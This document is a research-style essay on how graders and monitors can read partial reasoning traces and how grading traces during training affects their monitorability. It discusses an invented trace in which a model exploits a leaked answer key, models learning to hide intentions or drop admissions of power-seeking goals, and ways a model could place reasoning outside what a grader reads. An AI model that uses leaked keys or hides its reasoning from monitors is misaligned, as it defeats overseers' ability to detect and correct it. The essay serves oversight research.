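A summary replaces the wording of a trace, so a grader who wants to read only part of the original text has to decide which passages to read. The grader can pick passages at random, rely on an opponent who is trying to prove the solution wrong, or have a program that needs little compute go through the trace first.

### How much a random sample catches

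Suppose a trace has n steps, k of them reveal the fault, and the grader reads m steps chosen at random. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m steps from n. Of these samples, C(n − k, m) contain none of the revealing steps, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

In the invented 200-step trace, only one step mentions the answer key. A grader who reads 20 random steps has a 10% chance of seeing that step, and would have to read 180 random steps for a 90% chance. When a trace has only one revealing step, the chance of seeing it equals the share of steps that the grader samples.

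The false lemma would be easier to find if the model restated it with each use. If it appeared in ten steps, a random sample of 20 steps would include at least one of those ten about 66% of the time, and a sample of about 40 would have a 90% chance of doing so.

| Steps that show the fault, out of 200 | 20 steps read | 50 steps read | 100 steps read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% | 75% |
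| 10 | 66% | 95% | 99.9% |

Repetition makes a sample more likely to include a fault only if the fault itself is repeated. The five checking rounds take up half of the invented trace but mention the key only once. In a trace of 100 steps, a sample of 20 would have had a 20% chance of including that remark, so the extra text halves the chance. The grader gets another chance to see the lemma if a round derives the answer from it again, but not if the round only substitutes the answer into the original equation.

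*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how far real errors spread in agent runs. Annotators labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of tool-using agents as useful, neutral or wrong. They also marked as wrong every later step that depended on an error, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated.

In failed runs on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, 62.6% of steps were wrong, compared with 8.0% in successful runs on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. A typical failed GAIA run had about eight steps, five of them wrong, so two random steps would include a wrong one 89% of the time. A typical successful τ²-Bench run had about 13 steps, one of them wrong, so three random steps would include it only 23% of the time.

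Random sampling is therefore best at finding errors that spread, but these often ruin the result, and in those cases a grader can detect the failure from the outcome alone. Checking the outcome misses errors in successful runs, and a small sample will usually miss them too.

A grader may also miss a wrong step without its context, since a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake can look fine by itself. Fan and colleagues found neutral steps especially hard for models to judge. They point out that the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use the evidence it retrieved.

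How a grader should spread a fixed amount of reading depends on how many steps contain the fault. A grader with time to read 200 steps could read one 200-step trace in full or 20 random steps from each of ten such traces. If each trace contains one suspicious remark, both plans find one remark on average. If each trace contains a false lemma that appears in ten steps, the full reading exposes one faulty trace, while the samples include the lemma from between six and seven traces on average.

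With random sampling, unlike most other ways of choosing passages, the chance of missing a fault depends on how many steps show it, but not on where they are or how harmless they look. So a model can't avoid detection by mentioning the key late in the trace. Random samples also give unbiased estimates of averages, such as the share of steps in a large collection of traces that contain an arithmetic error.

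### Why spot checks work on some proofs

Spot checks can be extremely reliable if the author writes the proof in a form designed for them. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the author re-encodes a formal proof as a longer text. A checker then reads a few random positions and tests whether their contents are consistent with each other.

The PCP theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, shows that the number of positions a checker reads doesn't have to grow with the length of the proof. A correctly encoded proof of a true claim always passes. Any attempted proof of a false claim fails each check at least half the time, so its chance of passing ten independent checks is at most 1 in 1,024.

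This works because the encoding spreads each piece of information over the whole text. For example, a slope and a starting height define a straight line. Changing either one changes the line's height at every position, with at most one exception, so checking one random position will almost certainly reveal the change. Probabilistically checkable proofs use polynomials, which behave similarly but can carry much more information.

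The checking rounds in an ordinary trace don't have this property, because no fixed rule derives them from the earlier steps and the model can write any check. If a round relies on the same false lemma, every step in it may be consistent with the rest of the trace. The mistake at step 40 may then not be visible at step 130, so five rounds of agreement can leave a grader who reads random passages no more likely to find it.

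The theorem also doesn't cover everything a grader wants to check. Its basic guarantee concerns false claims, so a bad argument for a right answer may go undetected. The theorem requires a precise formal claim, and "the model didn't rely on a leaked key" is much harder to formalise than "the answer is 12".

Re-encoding a trace would first require translating it into formal logic, and a program could then check the whole proof directly. The translation is also difficult. In Chen and colleagues' tool, a language model translates each step into logical formulas, and a solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from its premises. The test fails if even a small assumption is left unstated, and both people and models often leave such assumptions out.

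### Letting an opponent choose the passage

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, needs no re-encoding. One model defends an answer and another tries to refute it. The judge reads only the disputed part of the argument. If the defender supports a disputed step with several smaller claims, the opponent picks one to attack, and this continues until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

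In the invented trace, the opponent could point to step 40 and name a negative integer for which the lemma fails. The judge would then need to read only the lemma and do one calculation. A random sample of 20 steps would usually miss step 40.

The judge can read so little because the opponent has read everything. Debate therefore moves the work of reading from the judge to a model without reducing the total. It also depends on the opponent being able to find the fault and gaining more by exposing it than by cooperating with the defender, and on the judge being able to tell a valid objection from a false one.

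The opponent must also be able to locate the fault. An opponent may have good reason to think an answer is wrong without knowing which of 200 plausible steps is to blame. With the leaked key, the opponent would point to step 170 only if the debate's rules treated using a key as a reason to reject the solution.

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) provides some evidence on two of these assumptions, although it tested single judges rather than debates. The study started with 450 mathematical solutions of 8 to 30 steps (median 13), in which human annotators had approved every step. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it.

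Three models then acted as judges in two tests. In the first, a judge saw one step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to name the faulty step or say there was none. Mittal and Arike measured false alarms by repeating both tests on the original solutions.

| Judge | One step: recall | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: recall | Whole solution: false alarms | Named the exact step |
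|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges were much more accurate when someone had already pointed them to the right step. Their balanced accuracy, the measure Yeadon and colleagues used for the physics solutions, works out at 0.83 to 0.91 for single steps and 0.67 to 0.77 for whole solutions. Part of the gap exists because judges can raise a false alarm at many more steps in a whole solution.

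This is encouraging for a debate judge but less so for the opponent. Used as opponents, these models would fail to name the faulty step in 32% to 44% of faulty solutions and would object to 40% to 55% of sound ones. The judge would have to reject those false objections even after hearing arguments for them, and this experiment included no such arguments. The models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

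### A cheap first reader

A selector is a cheap program or model that goes through the whole trace and passes some passages on to a more careful grader. As with summaries of summaries, the chances of success at the two stages multiply:

overall recall = selector's recall × grader's recall on the passages it receives

If the selector keeps 90% of decisive steps and the grader recognises 80% of those, the two together catch 72%. Of every 100 decisive steps, the selector drops 10 and the grader misses another 18. A better grader can catch only those 18, because it never sees the other 10.

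The 80% has to be measured on passages that the selector sent to the grader. A selector probably finds obvious faults most easily, and these are also the easiest for the grader to recognise, so the grader's recall could be higher on selected passages than on faults in general.

Using several selectors can reduce the first loss. If two selectors each miss 10% of decisive steps independently, a grader who reads everything that either picks will miss only 1% at this stage. Real selectors are likely to miss some of the same steps. In Mittal and Arike's single-step test, all three judges caught the altered step in 79.8% of cases and all three missed it in only a small fraction. Mittal and Arike estimate that combining judges could catch over 98%. However, the grader also receives every selector's false alarms.

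#### Leaving out steps that look like repeats

A selector could discard steps that closely resemble earlier ones. Nobody would then have to specify in advance what the grader is looking for. Min and colleagues built a detector for such steps as part of PUMA, their method for stopping a model early. The detector converts each step into a list of numbers called an embedding and calculates the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two steps. A high cosine means the steps have similar content.

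The detector needed special training because ordinary measures of similarity don't show whether a step is new. Two steps about the same subject can both advance the solution, and two steps with different wording can repeat the same check. The cut-off also depends on the task. It was 0.35 in the main experiments and 0.50 for programming problems.

By default, PUMA compares each step only with the one before. That is a cautious choice for stopping a model, but it would miss much of the repetition in the invented trace. Each checking round has 20 steps, so if a round repeats the one before it, the matching step is 20 places back. A selector would need to look back at least 20 steps.

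A more serious problem is that a step can resemble an earlier one and still contain a new error. In 408 of the 450 altered solutions in C2-Faith, the false step was at least 80% similar to the step it replaced, measured by matching characters. In some, only a number or sign changed, such as "subtract 19x" instead of "add 19x". Embeddings measure similarity differently, but a detector could easily treat such a step as a harmless repeat.

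A similarity detector might keep a remark about a leaked key, because the remark is new information. But PUMA's steps are one or more paragraphs long, so if the remark is one sentence in a paragraph of routine checking, the whole paragraph may look like a repeat.

#### Reading the most suspicious passages

A selector can also score each passage for signs of error and pass the worst ones to the grader. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from early reasoning models working on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, one for each subtask, and people with postgraduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors.

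Six process reward models scored the sections. For each trace, the researchers took the one, three or five lowest-scoring sections and divided the number of faulty ones by the largest number that selection could have contained. The table gives the averages for the best and weakest of the six models.

| Sections selected | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 9% |
| 3 | 69% | 43% |
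| 5 | 83% | 65% |

A trace scores zero if none of the selected sections is faulty, and at most 100% otherwise. The best model's 83% therefore means that the five sections it scored lowest included at least one faulty one in at least 83% of traces. Five sections are a little under a third of a trace of average length, so choosing them at random would score about 31% if no more than five sections were faulty.

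The advantage over chance is smaller than these two figures suggest. The traces had between 2 and 53 sections, and any trace with five or fewer automatically scores 100% because the selection includes every section.

The same process reward model did poorly as a grader. When the researchers had it flag every section that scored below a fixed threshold, it found only 30% of the faulty sections on average, and 35% of its flags were correct. It is more useful for choosing what to read first than for deciding what is wrong. But its scores reflect the quality of the reasoning, so a true remark about an answer key in an otherwise correct round would probably get an ordinary score.

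Chen and colleagues designed their tool to help people choose what to read. It checks facts against web sources, checks logic with the solver, and marks the sentences that fail. They tested it on 13 DeltaBench traces with 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 contained a checkable claim. Annotators labelled the errors in these sentences, including errors that the model later corrected.

| Method | Recall | Share of flags that were right |
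|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' tool | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5, yes-or-no question about each sentence | 66% | 43% |
| GPT-5, prompt adapted from DeltaBench | 4% | 5% |

About seven in ten of the tool's flags were wrong. Chen and colleagues accept this because a missed error can mislead users or send them back to search the whole trace, while a false flag only adds one extra check. The tool even flags a factual claim when it finds conflicting sources or none at all. A selector built from a general model can fail because of how its prompt is worded. GPT-5 found two thirds of the errors with one prompt and almost none with the other.

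The tool also links each conclusion to its premises, so a user can start from the final answer and read only the steps behind it. In one test, a machine learning student examined a trace about the baseball player with the most walks for the Yankees in 1977. The student followed the links and found a statistic that the model had first qualified with "but I'm not sure" and later treated as established.

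The student also found a line of reasoning about another player, Roy White, which the model had dropped without making the necessary comparison. The final answer didn't depend on those steps, so someone who followed only the links from the answer would have missed them. They would also miss the remark at step 170 if no later step builds on it.

#### Models that mark their own reasoning

A model could also mark the important places in its trace as it writes. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two open-weight models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to do this. They interrupted the original models after every step to get their answer at that point. Wherever the answer changed, they inserted the new answer into the trace with a marker in front of it, and they trained the models on the edited traces. Prompting alone had not produced this behaviour.

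The training did not reduce accuracy. Qwen3-8B went from 62.5% to 69.2% on the 2025 AIME problems, and the other model, GLM-Z1-9B, improved by about two points.

Cui and colleagues then trained a monitor to decide when the reasoning model should stop. On AIME, one version read only the sequence of marked answers and the number of lines between them, yet it still cut up to half of the tokens the model would otherwise have wasted. A version that read the full reasoning learned mostly to stop the model just before it would have stopped anyway, and was much worse at recognising attempts that would never reach the right answer.

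The markers helped less when a language model had to judge safety. In Hazardworld, a game in which an agent has to reach objects on a grid without breaking rules such as "avoid water", the researchers trained a monitor to predict whether a stretch of reasoning led to an unsafe action. The monitor was not good enough to rely on with either kind of trace. Its F1 score varied between 12% and 66% during training with marked traces, and between 22% and 49% with ordinary ones.

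By contrast, a simple program with explicit rules classified the marked actions almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 99.5%. When the model chose an unsafe action, the program could replace it with the last marked action that was safe in over 80% of cases. The agent's success rate rose from 46% to 96%. The markers made the candidate actions easy to find, but the monitor still needed a reliable way to judge them.

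A grader who reads only the marked places sees only what the developers trained the model to mark. In the invented trace, a model trained to mark changes of answer would mark neither the lemma nor the remark about the key. After the first answer at step 100, the marked record would show no change. Cui and colleagues also caution that the markers are learned tendencies, not guarantees, so a missing marker doesn't prove that nothing happened.

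### When less text makes a better grader

Selection always risks losing the decisive step, but a shorter text may make the remaining faults easier to notice. Monitors sometimes detect more misbehaviour when they see less of the transcript. Selection improves overall recall if

selector's recall × grader's recall on the selection > grader's recall on the full trace

With the earlier figures, selection is better than reading the full trace if the same grader would catch fewer than 72% of the faults in a full read. Reading fewer steps can also reduce false alarms. At the earlier example's 0.3% chance of a false alarm per step, reading 20 steps instead of 200 would cut the chance of at least one false alarm from 45% to about 6%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a selector tends to choose steps that look suspicious.

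Several experiments suggest that graders do worse on longer texts. In AgentProcessBench, 20 language models labelled every step of each run, and Fan and colleagues checked whether the first step each model marked as wrong was the first actual error. The best model was right for 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, accuracy on the first error was 10.79 to 21.67 percentage points lower, depending on the model, and accuracy on individual steps was 3.8 to 13.49 points lower.

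Length is probably only part of the reason. Harder tasks lead to longer runs, and failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets. A longer run also gives the grader more steps to choose from. In addition, a grader gets full credit for reporting no errors in a run that has none, and short, successful runs are probably more often error-free. The runs averaged eight or nine agent steps, so results from even the longest quarter are weak evidence about traces with hundreds of steps.

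The DeltaBench results show a similar decline. Language models that read the whole trace and listed its faulty sections did noticeably worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models were steadier across lengths, which He and colleagues attribute to these models scoring the sections one after another, but they did worse overall. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an average F1 score of only 41%. All of these graders are now old, and newer ones may stay accurate on much longer traces.

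Neither benchmark includes the same fault in both a short and a long version of the same trace, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of difficulty. The results make it plausible that a good selection of passages would help a grader, but they don't show how much.

A grader who can't find the exact faulty step may still find the right area, which helps in choosing what to read. When Mittal and Arike's judges reported a fault in a whole solution, the step they named was within two steps of the actual fault in 76% to 81% of cases. Counting the faults the judges missed, a reader who checked the named step and the two steps on each side would have seen the altered step in 68% to 74% of faulty solutions, compared with 56% to 68% for the named step alone.

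Five steps are more than a third of a typical 13-step solution, so the saving is modest. It would be far larger in a 200-step trace if the guesses stayed equally close, but this experiment can't show whether they would. The judges tended to name a step too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average, so it would make sense for a grader to read more steps after the named one than before it.

Whoever prepares a selection should also mark what they left out. Mittal and Arike removed steps from the middle of sound solutions and asked the same judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 10% of the middle steps missing, the average ratings were 3.75 to 3.90. With 70% missing, a little under half of a typical solution, they were still 2.91 to 3.29. Reference ratings from GPT-4.1, which was given the original solution and the list of removed steps, fell from 3.47 to 2.17. A grader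 who receives a few passages with unmarked gaps between them could easily take them for the whole argument.

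## What changes when the grade is used to train the model?

A grade used as a training reward changes what the model writes later. A developer who lets the grader skip text therefore has to ask whether reading it would make the reward more accurate, and what the model will learn to write in the parts the grader skips.

### Turning step scores into one reward

A process reward model scores each step, but training often needs a single number for the whole trace. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, write the total as

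R = A(r_1, r_2, …, r_T)

where r_t is the score of step t and A is a rule for combining the scores, such as their mean or sum. Developers can also take the minimum or multiply the scores together.

Suppose a trace has four forward steps, meaning steps before the first candidate answer. One is false and scores 0.1, while the other three score 0.95. The model then writes 16 confirmatory steps, each of which scores 0.95 because nothing is wrong with it on its own. The table compares this trace with a sound one in which every step scores 0.95.

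| Rule | Flawed, 4 steps | Flawed, 20 steps | Sound, 4 steps | Sound, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 2.95 | 18.15 | 3.80 | 19.00 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

When the grade is the mean of the step scores, the confirmatory steps shrink the gap between the flawed and the sound trace from 0.21 to 0.04. Averaging over five times as many steps makes the gap five times smaller, but it makes the noise from random scoring errors only about 2.2 times smaller if those errors are independent. Skipping the confirmatory steps would therefore give a clearer signal, even though the grader reads less.

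A model can also raise its grade by adding rounds of confirmatory steps. Each round raises the flawed trace's mean step score, and after 14 confirmatory steps that mean is higher than the mean of a sound trace whose steps all score 0.90. Summing the step scores makes the problem worse, because the flawed trace with its added rounds then scores nearly five times as much as the sound four-step trace. The same problem arises if training rewards each step separately and the model learns to maximise the total.

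Grading a trace by its lowest step score doesn't reward padding, because an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites *Stop Summation*, a paper whose subtitle recommends the minimum as all that a process reward model needs. But a single wrongly low score can ruin the reward for a sound trace. If each sound step has an independent 1% chance of such a score, this happens to about 4% of four-step traces and 18% of 20-step traces. Skipping the rounds helps here too, because fewer scored steps leave fewer chances for a wrongly low score. The minimum also penalizes a model for an error it later corrected, unless the developer excludes the faulty step.

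Under all four rules, skipping the later steps is justified only if they just confirm the answer. If one of them corrects it, a reward based on the first four steps punishes a trace that ended with the right answer. A rule that worked on stored traces may also stop working once a model trains on it, because the model can adapt to the cutoff. For example, if the grader reads only up to the first candidate answer, a model could earn a good score by guessing early and doing its risky reasoning afterwards.

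#### Does averaging also blunt a probe?

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, compared averages and maxima in a different setting. They trained probes to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful, using the model's activations from before it gave that response. One version averaged the activations across tokens, another kept the highest value so far in each dimension, and a third read only the latest token.

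As a trace gets longer, a running average responds less and less to each new token, as in the invented example. But this made little difference to detection. The researchers measured how often a probe scored a harmful case above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, it did so 92.5% of the time with maxima, 91.3% with averages and 72.0% with the latest token alone. Averages did better than maxima in 10 of the 28 combinations, and led by about nine points for both Gemma models with one kind of training data.

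Maxima separated the two classes more widely than averages did, which makes it easier to set a threshold. The typical harmful response scored 139 times as high as the typical harmless one with maxima, and 33 times as high with averages. Chrabąszcz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combining many tokens matters more than the choice between the two methods.

The study therefore only partly supports the argument against averaging. A probe learns how to use its averaged input, while the mean of step scores is a fixed formula. Signs of a harmful response also probably appear at many points in the activations, whereas the invented trace has only one bad step.

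### Which text should a process reward model score?

Developers trained most earlier process reward models on text like a reasoning model's final response, which is often a tidy step-by-step solution. Zou and colleagues point out that in a trace, the model instead branches, returns to earlier steps and revises its assumptions, and each step tends to be less closely connected to the trace as a whole.

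Zou and colleagues tested such a scorer on traces. They took 1,000 problems, each with one solution from DeepSeek-R1 and one from a Gemini model, and scored the solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, averaging over the steps. The scores for the two models' traces overlapped heavily. Scores based only on the final responses separated the two models somewhat more clearly.

They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 highest-scoring of 59,000 solutions, training it to imitate them. The model always trained on the trace and the response together, and only the text the scorer had read varied.

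| How the researchers got the 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| 72B scorer reading traces | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| 72B scorer reading final responses | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| Human selection | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |

The scorer did at least as well on every test when it skipped the trace. The differences, one more AIME problem and four more MATH-500 problems, are so small that they could easily be chance, but there is no sign that this scorer gained anything from reading the traces. An older scorer, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, read the traces and chose examples that gave worse results than random ones on all four tests.

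Zou and colleagues blame the mismatch between the traces and the scorers' training text. Averaging over long traces may also have contributed, since these traces probably contained many confirmatory steps, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

#### A scorer built for traces

Their own model, ReasonFlux-PRM, learns to score traces from 10,000 examples in mathematics and science. Its training target for each step combines three measures:

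- alignment, the similarity in meaning between the step and the final response
- quality, a judgement by a strong model such as GPT-4o on whether the step is sound
- coherence, how closely the step connects to the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces

A further score covers the whole trajectory. Zou and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version chose better training data than both the 72-billion-parameter scorer and the human selection. They report average gains of 12.1% in fine-tuning, 4.5% in reinforcement learning and 6.3% when the scorer picks the best of several answers.

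This target could cause two problems for an auditor. The formula gives the most weight to whichever of the three measures is highest, so a step that is relevant and coherent but false loses less than it would in a plain average. The alignment measure is also designed to lower the score of off-topic text. The remark about the answer key at step 170 of the invented 200-step trace would have little in common with the final response, so training on this reward might teach the model to leave such remarks out. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the measure doesn't distinguish an admission from any other digression.

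#### Scoring steps that the model later corrects

Self-correction also causes problems when the labels for a process reward model come from counting how many continuations end correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a false step can get a high score if the model tends to fix it later. It proposes having a language model read each successful continuation and check whether the continuation explicitly corrects that step.

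Suppose the developer runs eight continuations from a false step. Six reach the right answer, five of them by correcting the step. The usual method scores the step 6/8, or 0.75. If the filter counts the five corrected runs as failures, the score falls to 1/8, or about 0.13. The filter has to read what came after the step to find the corrections, so a labeller who stopped at the first answer would miss many of them.

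*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) introduces a conditional reward model, which ties the scores of steps to the outcome of the whole solution. The researchers compared reinforcement learning using this reward with reinforcement learning using ordinary process rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed early with the ordinary rewards but improved with the conditional reward. The model trained with the conditional reward also used more phrases such as "let's check" per 1,000 tokens.

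The joint rise may be a sign of more meaningful reasoning, as the researchers believe, but a count of phrases can't distinguish a round that fixes an error from one that repeats the answer. Over 90% of the rounds in Kang and colleagues' traces repeated the answer. The two trends may also have a common cause. The collapse is the more useful result for a developer because it shows that a process reward can look reasonable and still ruin the model trained on it.

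### Confirmatory rounds as training data

Text that a grader can skip may still be worth keeping in the training data. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on traces with different numbers of rounds. They started with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each trace at a candidate answer, from the first to the sixth, and had the original model write a final response from there. They discarded the fewer than 0.5% of cases in which the response gave a different answer from the candidate at the cut.

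This produced six datasets. Traces with more rounds are longer, so Kang and colleagues reduced every dataset to 28 million tokens. The set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 problems, and the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405. The researchers then trained two older models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer saw half as many problems as those trained on traces cut at the first, but were 4.05 percentage points more accurate on average. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 points from changes after the first answer, so training on the additional answers barely helped the models to correct mistakes.

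Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds show a model several ways of solving the same problem, but they didn't test this explanation directly. Under a fixed token budget, more rounds mean fewer problems. For traces in which the model had already repeated a right answer many times, using the budget for extra rounds worked better in this comparison than using it for additional problems.

Accuracy showed no consistent trend as the share of training traces containing a correction increased. The researchers took about 6,000 problems for which they had one trace with a correction and one with only confirmatory rounds, and made five datasets in which the share of corrective traces ranged from zero to 100%. Each model's accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points across the datasets. The chance that a model followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama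 and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later rounds grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

A developer can therefore leave the rounds out of the score and still keep them in the text that the model imitates. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer wrote on average 5,636 more tokens after their first answer than models trained on traces cut at the first answer, which gives later graders much more to read if they want to read the traces in full.

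### Should the reward depend on the trace at all?

Process supervision rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. If only the answer counts, training reinforces a lucky guess as much as a valid argument. A grader who reads the steps can also mark where the reasoning went wrong, which gives training more information than a single grade on 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

A model trained on the grade may learn to write what the grader likes without changing what it does. Korbak and colleagues explain that when only the answer earns a reward, training shapes the trace only to help the model reach that answer. Rewarding the trace itself could make it a less faithful record of how the model decides. They cite Baker and colleagues, who found in March 2025 that penalising models for bad thoughts led them to hide their intentions.

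The two sides often have different graders in mind. When a mathematics scorer marks down a false lemma, the easiest way for the model to raise its score may be to do better mathematics. A monitor that penalises stated plans to cheat can give the same score to a model that stops cheating and to one that still cheats but no longer says so. The distinction isn't clean, because a scorer built for quality can also penalise an honest remark, as the alignment measure in ReasonFlux-PRM illustrates.

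OpenAI now advises against letting the automated graders that set rewards see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. This is one of the initial guidelines for reinforcement learning in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also call for live monitoring with high recall to catch misbehaviour.

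#### When graders see traces by accident

Developers have found this separation hard to maintain. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an assessment of an OpenAI report by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two failures. At OpenAI, some graders had access to the traces of recent models during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training trajectories. At Anthropic, traces were visible in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

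OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the model stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the measure didn't change. Redwood mostly agrees and says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

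The remaining concern is about rare remarks. Redwood imagines that a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader lowers the reward in those cases and no others. The share of all trajectories with a lowered reward would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through a slip.) Over a long training run, the model could still learn to leave out the remark. Nothing else in its traces would change, so the general measure would stay constant and the developer would see no warning.

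Redwood considers such an outcome unlikely and puts the chance that training suppressed remarks of this general kind at roughly 3%. In this scenario, the trace would probably still show the model planning a harmful action, but the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

OpenAI also described experiments in which various amounts of training on traces did not change several properties of the traces. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any affected model did. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident a trace sounds, but doubts that the result applies to rare admissions, which may respond to training at a different speed.

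#### Training the trace to be informative

A third position accepts pressure on the trace but chooses a different target. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues argue that developers should train models directly to write traces that help a monitor. They reward a trace C for how much it reveals about the output Y, beyond what the prompt X already reveals:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

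H stands for a reader's uncertainty about the output. The first term is that uncertainty after reading only the prompt, and the second is what remains after reading the trace as well. If the trace adds no information about the output, the difference is zero.

This reward needs no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model has no particular detector to evade. In their summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report tests on three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors. One had learned to compress its traces, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Training with this reward improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces.

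These results weaken the claim that any training on traces makes them less trustworthy. But the reward encourages the model to keep information that helps predict its output, and an auditor also wants other information. By step 170 of the invented trace, the model has already stated and rechecked its answer several times. The remark about the key makes the output hardly more predictable, so the model would gain almost no reward by keeping it. A model could even score well by drafting its final response inside the trace without explaining how it got there. However, Bakker and Anwar report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that their models did more than draft the response.

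### What happens to the text that the grader skips?

Partial grading is a compromise between showing the grader the whole trace and hiding all of it. Suppose a grader reads only the first 100 steps of the invented trace, and the reward depends on this grade and a check of the final answer. The model then has no direct incentive to remove the remark at step 170, and an auditor can still find it.

Reinforcement learning normally makes the whole successful trace more likely, including the parts that no grader read. If using the answer key leads to right answers, the model will probably use it more often. The reward then strengthens a habit that is visible in the skipped text, but that evidence is useful only if someone reads it.

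Random sampling has the opposite effect. If the grader reads 20 of the 200 steps, chosen afresh for each trace, it sees the remark in one trace out of ten. The expected penalty for the remark would be a tenth of what it would be with a full reading, so the model would still learn to drop the remark, but more slowly. Redwood expects weak pressure to add up, at least for simple training methods with small updates. If so, a million traces graded from a 10% sample would put about as much pressure on the remark as 100,000 traces graded in full.

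| What the reward grader reads | Direct pressure on the remark at step 170 | What training does about the leaked key |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | None | Strengthens its use |
| Steps 1 to 100 and the answer | None | Strengthens its use |
| 20 random steps and the answer | A tenth of full pressure | Weakly discourages using it or mentioning it |
| All 200 steps and the answer | Full | Discourages using it or mentioning it |

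The last two rows apply only if the grader recognises the remark and penalises it. In both cases, the developer doesn't know whether the model will stop using the key or only stop making the remark.

#### Pressure can spread

The same network writes the graded and the ungraded text, so training on one could change the other. Korbak and colleagues warn that training can put some pressure on traces even when the reward doesn't use them. Redwood says researchers have observed reinforcement learning on outputs affecting traces, and thinks this spillover could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It gives no figures, and its claim is about spillover from the final output to the trace. Spillover between two halves of one trace might well be stronger, because they are closer in style and content, but that is a guess.

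Models can also inherit habits through their training data. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of older ones, and Redwood worries that this passes on traces that are already hard to monitor. A new model could therefore learn to leave things out of its traces even if no grader ever read them.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, provides indirect support. The researchers found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase "CoT controllability", roughly a model's ability to control what it writes in its trace. A model with more control could more easily keep a remark out of the trace. The researchers call controllability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Their finding doesn't show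 how much of the increase in controllability comes from pressure on graded text.

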